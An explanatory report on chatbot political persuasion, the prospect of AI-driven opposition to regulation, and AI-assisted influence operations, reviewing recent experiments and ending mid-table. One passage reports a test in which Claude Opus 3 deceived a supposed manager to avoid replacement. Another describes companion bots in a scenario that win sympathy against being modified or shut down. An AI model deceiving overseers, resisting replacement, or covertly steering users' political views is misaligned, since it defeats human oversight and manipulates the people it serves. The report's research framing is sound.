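# AI persuasion, the regulation of AI, and foreign influence operations

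## The two concerns and the terms needed to assess them

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to hold conversations, argue a case and write in almost any voice. Hundreds of millions of people deal with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks published in February 2026. This has raised two political concerns. One is that AI could become persuasive enough to stop governments from regulating it. The other is that foreign powers could use AI to divide a population. People often raise these concerns together, but they depend on different assumptions. A chatbot's success in arguing about tax policy, for example, is weak evidence that a foreign campaign can make neighbours hate each other.

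Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, whether honestly or not. It doesn't require intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, because a model can lead people to a view that no designer chose. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose conversations with the company's LaMDA model in 2022 convinced him that it was sentient.

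Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Its opposite is rational persuasion, in which honest argument brings someone to a belief they authentically endorse. Researchers disagree about the boundary between the two.

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The material it spreads may be genuine. In 2016, for example, Russian military intelligence stole real emails from the Democratic National Committee, the US Democratic Party's governing body, and leaked them through a hacktivist persona it had invented. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, treats this as one of the most consequential operations on record.

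### How the worry about regulation developed

The early statements come from LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. Some contributors had suggested that AI-powered propaganda might drive everyone effectively insane. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) thought this unlikely and expected slow progress, improving defences and "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one".

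*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, later made a more detailed case. It starts with reasons for doubt: evolution should have left people hard for strangers to manipulate, political canvassing barely moves votes, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. But AI might increase the time that can be spent persuading each person. Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and a developer with a chatbot might be able to give every voter a charismatic companion, which no campaign can do.

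Training one also looked affordable. A developer could pay people $20 an hour to chat with a model and report their opinions afterwards, and $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. Barnes gave a 30% chance that companion bots about as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and a 15% chance for something much stronger. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up".

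In that post, the idea that persuasion might block regulation appears in one sentence of a pessimistic ten-year scenario. In it, companies facing unfavourable rules use their companion bots to win public sympathy, and users come to sympathise with a companion that is supposedly afraid of being modified or shut down. Overall, Barnes judged the threat from persuasion to be perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

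Burtell and Woodside paid more attention to institutions. Ideas normally spread when people persuade others, who persuade others in turn. An AI system that talks directly to millions of people could skip those steps, and political institutions might be unprepared for the resulting "ideological shock". Later in 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*).

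The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It describes growing laboratory evidence of manipulation but little systematic evidence of widespread or effective manipulation outside the laboratory. It leaves open whether the risk will rise sharply or level off. None of these texts is mainly about legislation, so anyone testing the claim about regulation must first assemble the argument.

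### What would have to be true

For persuasion to defeat regulation, five things have to hold together.

1. Models have to shift views substantially. In two large research projects, conversations with leading models moved attitudes on a political issue by roughly 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both. Whether that is enough depends on the margin. Ten points could sink a bill that splits the public and leave a very popular one standing. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* quotes David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both projects, on the mood among political scientists: "it's really hard to change peoples' opinions".

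2. The persuasion has to reach enough voters, or the officials who decide. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* points to the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to engage with political chatbots at all. Officials are few, which makes them cheaper to reach, but they also hear from every side for a living.

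3. The shift has to last and survive counter-argument. Outside the laboratory people meet competing views, and a mistaken change of mind costs them more. Barnes describes a way round this. The persuader doesn't have to win once and for all if people trust it above other sources and return before the effect wears off.

4. Those who control the models have to want the rules blocked. Rival developers may want different rules, and one company's chatbot arguing for a bill could blunt another's arguing against it.

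5. All this has to happen faster than regulators respond. Barnes expected AI companions and assistants to take several years to spread, and expected public outrage at any evidence of AI-powered political persuasion. That leaves some time to act, though the same post doubts that outrage produces good remedies.

The argument needs all five conditions to hold, so it can be no stronger than the weakest of them. If each had, for illustration, an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). But they probably aren't independent. A company whose assistant half a country consults every morning would have reach, repetition and quite possibly a motive all at once, so multiplying the odds may understate the danger. The five conditions also describe what it would take to defeat a bill outright, and delaying it or removing one clause would take much less.

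### Companies, states and AI systems as persuaders

A company that runs a popular chatbot owns both the model and the channel, and it has an obvious interest in opposing rules that would cost it money. Many companies are beginning to place sponsored content in AI conversations, so they are already developing the commercial means to steer a chat. Regulators can act against a company because it has customers and a legal address.

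Foreign states usually have to hide who they are and work through platforms owned by others. A government might want a rival's AI rules weakened so that its own firms can sell there, or tightened so that the rival's developers slow down. Evidence that a state runs influence operations therefore doesn't show that it wants AI left unregulated.

The third candidate is an AI system acting on its own aims, which would have a motive if human oversight obstructed those aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes this among its loss-of-control scenarios and reproduces a small example. Researchers instructed the language model Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it would be replaced. The model decided in its written reasoning to play dumb, and told the supposed manager that it was the new model. It deceived one overseer to protect a goal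 the researchers had given it, which is a much smaller task than swaying a legislature.

Another, less dramatic route involves no plan. Training that rewards a model for pleasing its users may also reward manipulation. Burtell and Woodside suggest that people could drift towards beliefs that make them more predictable or more profitable as customers.

### Dividing a population

Attempts to set a foreign population against itself predate language models. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg that ran fake social media accounts, covertly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas, on 21 May 2016. One was a protest against an Islamic cultural centre and the other was a counter-protest. According to Nimmo, fewer than a dozen people came to the first and about 60 to the second, and no one was injured.

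The organisers didn't need to convince anybody, since they could recruit people who already held the relevant views. A campaign against an AI bill has to push opinion in one direction, whereas a campaign to divide people can use contradictory messages to push two groups apart or make each angrier and more visible to the other.

AI makes it easy to produce this kind of two-sided content. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us*, cite accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI to write polarising posts for both ends of the political spectrum. Hinds et al. suspect that the main risk comes from scale, speed and coordination more than from the persuasiveness of any single message. Private firms do similar work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude models to rewrite the same news story with opposite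 ideological slants for different audiences.

This standard is lower than the one for blocking a law, but it is harder to tell when someone has met it. Nimmo asks whether the turnout in Houston was a success or the lack of violence a disappointment, and nobody can say without knowing what the organisers wanted. Researchers also have to measure separately whether the population became more divided, because divisive posts alone don't show that.

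### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most figures for the persuasiveness of chatbots come from randomised experiments. Researchers typically ask people how much they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them either to a conversation in which the model argues for one side or to a control group that talks about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the question again. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in every other way, so a gap between them larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the persuasion.

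In an invented example, a thousand people rate the statement "Companies should have to pass a safety test before releasing a new AI model". Half of them talk to a chatbot that argues against the statement, and the other half talk to a chatbot about cooking. Afterwards, the cooking group averages 60 and the other group 54, so the effect is 6 percentage points. To compare this with studies that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers are spread. With an SD of 24 points, the effect is 6 ÷ 24, or 0.25 SD. If the answers were less spread out, with an SD of 12 points, the same 6-point effect would be 0.5 SD.

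An average shift of six points could come from everyone moving by 6 or from one person in ten moving by 60, so it doesn't mean that 6% of people changed sides. The number who cross the midpoint of 50 depends on where they started. If the answers follow a bell curve with an SD of 24, a fall in the average from 60 to 54 cuts the share of people above 50 from about 66% to 57%. A fall from 80 to 74 cuts it only from about 89% to 84%.

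Percentage points can also measure different things. In one table, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 12-point change in agreement on policy issues near a 40-point rise in people's error rate in a sabotage experiment. The second number is larger, but it isn't evidence of stronger political persuasion.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who uncover a live influence operation have no control group, and they seldom find the operation at its start. Nimmo concluded that they cannot in practice measure whether it changed people's minds, and proposed that they track its spread instead, since content has to reach a community before it can change anyone there. Counting views was already a popular shortcut. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts between January 2015 and August 2017. That figure covers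 only Facebook, and it doesn't show how often users saw the posts or what they thought of them.

The Breakout Scale has six categories. To place an operation in one, an investigator finds where the operators first planted their content and then looks for the moments when it spread to new communities.

| Category | What investigators observe | Example from Nimmo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within a couple of hours |
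| Two | Spread on one platform, or presence on several without spread | A pro-Chinese spam network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Spread through several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, from a fake Iranian website, that Reuters briefly reported |
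| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leaked Democratic emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

A rating describes an operation at one moment. The Internet Research Agency had little breakout in 2014, reached the top of the scale in 2016 and had fallen back by 2018. Anthropic used the scale to rate the operations it disrupted in 2025 and 2026, with ratings from Category Two to Category Four.

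A high rating doesn't show that anything changed. The Houston rallies belong in Category Six because the organisers told people to bring guns, however few turned up. Even hostile press coverage counts towards Category Four, because it carries the content to a new audience.

Low ratings can also mislead. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a conference paper, argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure, such as fake personas that build relationships or settle into a community. Private conversations with chatbots are even harder to rate. If a model talked one legislator out of supporting a bill, investigators would have no public post to trace.

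## What makes a chatbot persuasive

The argument about regulation depends first on chatbots being able to change the minds of people who talk politics with them. Large experiments published in 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that they can. The cause of this effect matters as well as its size, because the cause determines who can have a persuasive chatbot. A few rich companies would control the technology if persuasiveness came mainly from a model's size, but anyone could use it if persuasiveness came from a well-chosen instruction.

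The most detailed test of what makes a chatbot persuasive is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the participant of a set position, and measured the effect in points on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, relative to a control group. Participants needed only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven, over about nine minutes.

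Conversation adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness. In the UK experiments, a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one, but the UK experiments were much larger and so better able to detect a gap of three points. They also found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

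### Size, training, prompts and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues varied four things separately.

| What changed | Comparison | Change in effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | Ten times more computation in the original training | +1.6 |
| The developer's own post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, by choosing the best of several replies | Open models | +2.3 |
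| The same method | Commercial models | +0.6 |
| Post-training for persuasion, by imitating successful conversations | Open models | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Prompt | "Provide facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Personalisation | With and without data about the user | +0.4 |

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers took open models, which anyone can download and modify, and gave them all the same training in conversation. The largest had about 800 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest. The larger models were reliably more persuasive, but size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among commercial models, which companies train further by undisclosed methods. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both.

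The later of the two versions of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier one, though they are probably the same size. That gain is larger than the 3.2 points the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the versions.

Post-training is further training of a finished model to change its behaviour. The researchers tried two ways of using it to increase persuasion. The simpler was to train models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which had almost no effect. The other used a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's output. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted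 effect.

The reward model made a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop, and whoever runs one can ignore big developers' safeguards. A foreign influence operation or a small lobbying firm could therefore run a chatbot nearly as persuasive as the commercial models of a year or so earlier. Commercial models gained much less from the method, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

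The prompts used strategies from theories of persuasion, including storytelling, moral reframing (putting the case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a doorstep campaigning technique that relies on listening and personal experience). An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

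Personalisation has worried the public most, largely because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy widely reported to have aimed messages at individual voters in 2016. The researchers gave models each person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine facts such as age, gender and party. No method of using these data added more than one point. A chatbot without a profile still responds to what the user writes, so the experiment measured only what a profile adds to that.

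### Candidates and campaign advertisements

Participants had probably seldom thought about many of the 707 issues. Persuading people about candidates in a national election should be harder. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, then measured their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale.

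| Election | Participants | Gap between the rival chatbots (points) | Gap when the chatbots had to avoid facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | No such test |
| Canada, federal, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

These figures compare two groups that heard opposite cases, whereas the UK experiments compared persuasion with no persuasion. Most of the gap comes from people who talked to the opposing candidate's chatbot. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University account (Waldron, 2026), reports that in the United States the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Stated votes also shifted in Canada, where the share of people who said they would vote for Mark Carney differed by 8.4 percentage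 points depending on which chatbot they had talked to.

The American effect was most likely so small because opinions were already settled. Earlier research on campaigns found that voters change their views most when they learn about candidates they know little about, and by late 2024 most Americans probably knew plenty about Trump. A side experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Among the 193 participants without a strong view, chatbots arguing opposite sides left people 22.7 points apart.

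How long these shifts last is less certain than the usual summary suggests. When the researchers contacted the American participants again more than a month later, about a third of the change in candidate preference appeared to remain. They estimated this by measuring how far each person had moved straight after the conversation and how much of that movement was left. The share would be a quarter if everyone who did not come back had returned to their old view. Comparing the two randomised groups directly at follow-up gives a similar estimate, but it is too small to distinguish from zero with this sample size. A third of 2.9 points is also only about one point. The one-month result from the UK experiments is firmer.

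Judging whether these effects are large requires a comparison with ordinary campaigning. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but that estimate comes from different people and settings than the chatbot results. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested chatbots and an advertisement in the same experiment. Across two experiments with 19,145 participants, they tested seven models on two American issues: whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

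The researchers counted how many people ended up on the persuader's side, rather than measuring the average shift on a 100-point scale. On tuition fees, a video of 30 to 60 seconds with a human advocate raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is weaker because participants saw a blank page instead of the video due to a technical fault, so the researchers took the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

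The chatbots were roughly one and a half to two times as persuasive as the advertisements. That ratio is more informative than the raw numbers, because people in a survey pay attention, hear no counterargument, and answer immediately. An advertisement that moves 6 or 13 people in a hundred under those conditions plainly doesn't move as many on television, and the same conditions probably inflate the chatbots' results too. The ratio also doesn't account for time. The advertisement took a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven exchanges, so the advertisement may have persuaded more people per minute of attention.

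The second experiment, in November 2025, compared four companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 18.7% of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. Claude had also come first and Grok last, or close to it, in August. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether GPT-5 or Gemini 3 was more persuasive.

### Why facts work, and when they don't

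Hackenburg and colleagues think that one mechanism, the number of checkable claims a model makes, explains most of their results. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Training and prompting that made a model more persuasive also tended to increase the number of claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the versions they tested, and for 75% among commercial models.

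The results support the view that new information moves people in the direction it points, more or less regardless of where they started. They are a surprise for another school of political psychology, which holds that partisans reason to defend their group and so dismiss inconvenient evidence. On the first view, human campaigners just rarely have the right information to hand. A chatbot can answer a voter's doubt about a particular figure within a second. The machine's authority seems to matter less. Waldron describes a separate experiment in which a chatbot's arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs even in participants who thought it was a human expert.

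A correlation between claims and persuasion doesn't prove that the claims cause the persuasion. Lin et al. came closer to a causal test when they told some chatbots to avoid facts, which removed more than half of the effect in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland. Chen et al. object that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general, which could explain part of the drop.

Another test limited the AI's speed and the length of its replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. A typical reply from a debater had 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the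 AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have said, and made one version of the AI write about 50 words per reply at human speed. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

When limited to a human's pace, a 2026 model argues about as well as an excellent debater who has studied its methods. The rest of its advantage comes from writing more. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because a shorter message contains less of everything.

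The strongest contrary evidence comes from experiments by Chen and colleagues, who gave newer models the information prompt that had worked best in the UK. The prompt made no difference overall, though Claude and Grok did slightly better with it and GPT-5 did much worse. GPT-5 persuaded 11.0 people in a hundred with the prompt and 20.4 without it. GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in August. When the researchers had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, citing named sources and numbers was not associated with opinion change. Suggesting a practical action, such as ringing a state representative, had the strongest positive association, while arguing directly against the user had a negative one.

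These ratings show only what accompanied persuasion, and a chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the user is already being persuaded. That can't explain the drop for the GPT models, which was measured under random assignment. Perhaps newer models already use plenty of facts, and an instruction to add more displaces something else that was working. Without such an instruction, GPT-5 made unusually many practical suggestions. The safest conclusion is that rich, relevant information makes a chatbot more persuasive, but the best instruction for producing it depends on the model and may change with the next release.

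Appeals to values can backfire, a risk that factual argument seems to avoid. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), chatbots presented the same budget facts about US defence spending in either a pacifist or a fiscally conservative light. People tended to move towards the chatbot's position when the framing suited their politics, but many moved away from it when the framing didn't. Over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot arguing for higher spending became more opposed to it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study had just 336 participants, covered one topic and used a 2024 model.

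### The cost in accuracy

If claims persuade, it matters whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study and had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

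The changes that raised persuasion mostly lowered the share of claims that were accurate. With the information prompt, that share fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 points less accurate. GPT-3.5 made fewer false claims than GPT-4.5, which is more than two years newer.

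Two explanations fit this pattern. False claims might persuade better than true ones because a model can tailor them to the argument. Or they might be a by-product of pushing a model to keep producing facts, so that it eventually runs out of true ones and makes some up. David Rand, a senior author on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, suspects the second. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, quotes him as saying "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

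The data tend to support his view. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims did not add to persuasiveness once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness may not be inevitable, either. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations made them almost five percentage points more accurate without changing how persuasive they were. A model with more accurate knowledge might be able to keep making many factual claims for longer before it starts inventing them.

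Removing a chatbot's false claims would not stop it from persuading people. It can give twenty true facts on one side of a question and omit the twenty on the other, and a fact-checker would pass every one of them. In all three countries that Lin et al. studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. According to Waldron, Gordon Pennycook, another senior author, thinks this mirrors what people share on social media.

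The UK researchers also estimated the effect of a chatbot that combines the best model, prompt, training and personal data. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, nearly double the rate for an average version.

### From opinion to action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, because a change of opinion puts little pressure on a government if nobody acts on it. In two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked with a leading model about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. The model had to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. A signature counted only if the person went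 to the petition's page, entered a name and email address and submitted them.

In the first experiment, conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second, which used newer models and different strategies, the increase was 19.7 points. People also gave slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition. In the 2026 contest with human experts, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British firm at raising real donations for Save the Children when both used the same medium.

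The researchers then checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions also collected the most signatures, and found no such link. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

Those correlations alone are weak evidence. With eight data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. They also compare versions of a chatbot rather than individual people, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. Better evidence is that the information prompt was the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. The prompt that raised signatures most, by 23.7 points, let the model choose freely among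 all the techniques, including stirring up emotion, asking for small commitments first and planning exactly when and how to act. How much people felt they had learned was closely related to the change in opinions but unrelated to signing.

The two effects also came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Lin et al. saw something similar before the US election, where each chatbot made its own side's supporters a little more likely to say they would vote but had no significant effect on whether the other side's supporters said so. Political scientists call this mobilisation, and distinguish it from persuasion in the narrow sense of changing minds. Mobilisation may be more useful to a campaign trying to stop a bill, because legislators hear from the people who write to them,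 and a campaign can get many supporters to write without changing any opponent's mind.

Signing a petition takes a minute, and the participants were paid to have the conversation, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot could get someone to attend a hearing or change their vote.

### Is there a ceiling?

The UK data suggest that persuasiveness grows slowly with model size. The average effect of a leading model in 2025 was 10.6 points. If the trend holds, a model trained with ten times as much computation would average about 12 points, and one trained with a hundred times as much just under 14. Those gains are modest given the enormous cost. Post-training could increase persuasiveness faster, as the GPT-4o update did, and nobody has shown how far it can go.

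Chen et al. go further and attribute the newer models' lead to recent gains in general ability, because an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found an older Claude model no more persuasive than human campaigning. But Grok 4, which was among the most capable models of its time by the benchmarks they cite, finished last in their own ranking. Comparing the two rounds can't show whether persuasiveness grew from one generation of models to the next either, because the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view in the second round but not in the first.

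The AI systems in the later contest with debaters included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, all newer than any model in the 2025 experiments. The systems moved people by about 13 or 14 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 GPT-4o and an estimated 15.9 for a chatbot with every advantage. Because the issues differed, these numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate. But they don't suggest that persuasiveness rose as sharply as models' abilities in coding and mathematics did over the same period.

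The curve may flatten for several reasons. Some theories of communication hold that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, which would limit persuasion no matter how much computing power is used. The scale also has a maximum, so someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can rise by only 20 points. And if the AI's lead over good debaters comes from volume, the models may already have used up most of that advantage, because they write faster than anyone can read. Further gains would have to come from choosing better arguments for each person, where the 2026 models were only level with the best humans.

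However, no experiment has yet found a limit to improvement. People who disagreed at the start moved 26 points under the best conditions in 2025, so there was clearly room to improve. The experiments described here tested no models released after the first half of 2026, and the newest they included were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and others from that period. The evidence so far fits gradual growth better than a hard ceiling or a sudden jump. Post-training is the most likely source of a surprise.

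Chatbot persuasion may reach a practical limit before a psychological one, because all of these results depend on people sitting through a conversation about politics. Voters in the *Nature* experiments even knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Covert persuasion looks much weaker, and it barely changed opinions in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

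### Persuasion about AI policy

None of the experiments described here measured persuasion on AI regulation separately. The UK study's main results pool all 707 issues, so they give no separate figure for rules on AI companies. The closest case is a petition in the 2026 experiments on action, in which Liberty, a civil liberties group, opposed facial recognition. The rise in signatures was fairly consistent across the petitions in the first experiment, so there's no sign that chatbots are more or less persuasive on a technology issue. But the chatbot in that case argued for a limit on AI, while an industry campaign would argue against one.

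Results on other subjects suggest that opinions on AI rules would be easier to move than opinions on a presidential candidate, because few voters know the details of an AI bill. Unfamiliar questions, such as the one on psychedelics, produced the largest shifts. In the contest with human experts, the AI's lead was somewhat bigger among people who knew little about the issue.

Self-interest may make a chatbot less persuasive. Users might discount its arguments against regulating its own maker, because it has an obvious stake in the outcome that it doesn't have on the minimum wage. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. Whether a commercial motive has the same effect is an open question. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by having the same chatbot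 argue for and against a real AI bill and reminding only half of the participants who built it.

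## Why persuasion weakens in everyday use

A political message can change a vote only if the voter receives and accepts it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller. In survey experiments, researchers pay people to sit through the conversation, which guarantees that they receive the message. The results therefore measure only acceptance.

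To see how hard the first step is, the same researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to their chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate below 1%. If 130 million American adults saw the advertisements, the researchers estimated, the result would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, equal to roughly 0.04% of the people who saw them.

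One study puts the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot at $48 to $74, compared with $100 for online video advertising, but the comparison rests on an assumption that favors the chatbot. For the study, 12 academics and campaign professionals estimated how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life. Their median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The calculation uses 1% for the video and 100% for the chatbot. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, making it much cheaper than the chatbot. A conversation that someone chose to have may lose less of its effect outside a survey than a video people have to sit through, but it probably loses some.

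People also think badly of this kind of campaigning. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) described campaign contacts to 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents judged contact by an AI chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than contact by a human, and they judged openly persuasive contact more harshly than informative contact. However, the AI label did not clearly reduce their willingness to take part, and they were reacting to descriptions rather than real contacts.

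A campaign with an openly persuasive chatbot has to recruit users one at a time, while the owner of a popular assistant already has users and could try to persuade them without telling them.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, of Columbia and Yale, tested this in a summer 2026 field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and ran it on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled.

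Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the service, using it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 632 kept it too but had a single, openly persuasive conversation in the final survey. The remaining 1,422 had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers added this instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation.

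The chatbot's instructions were to add a sentence or two for or against UBI if a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, but only where it fitted and at most once per conversation. Participants talked about whatever they liked and earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians of both parties have backed similar ideas, and it relates to many everyday subjects. AI developers are also interested in it as a response to job losses, so a company might want to promote it.

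| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in attitudes to UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying adults $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Rise in agreement that the chatbot was "trying to persuade me" (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

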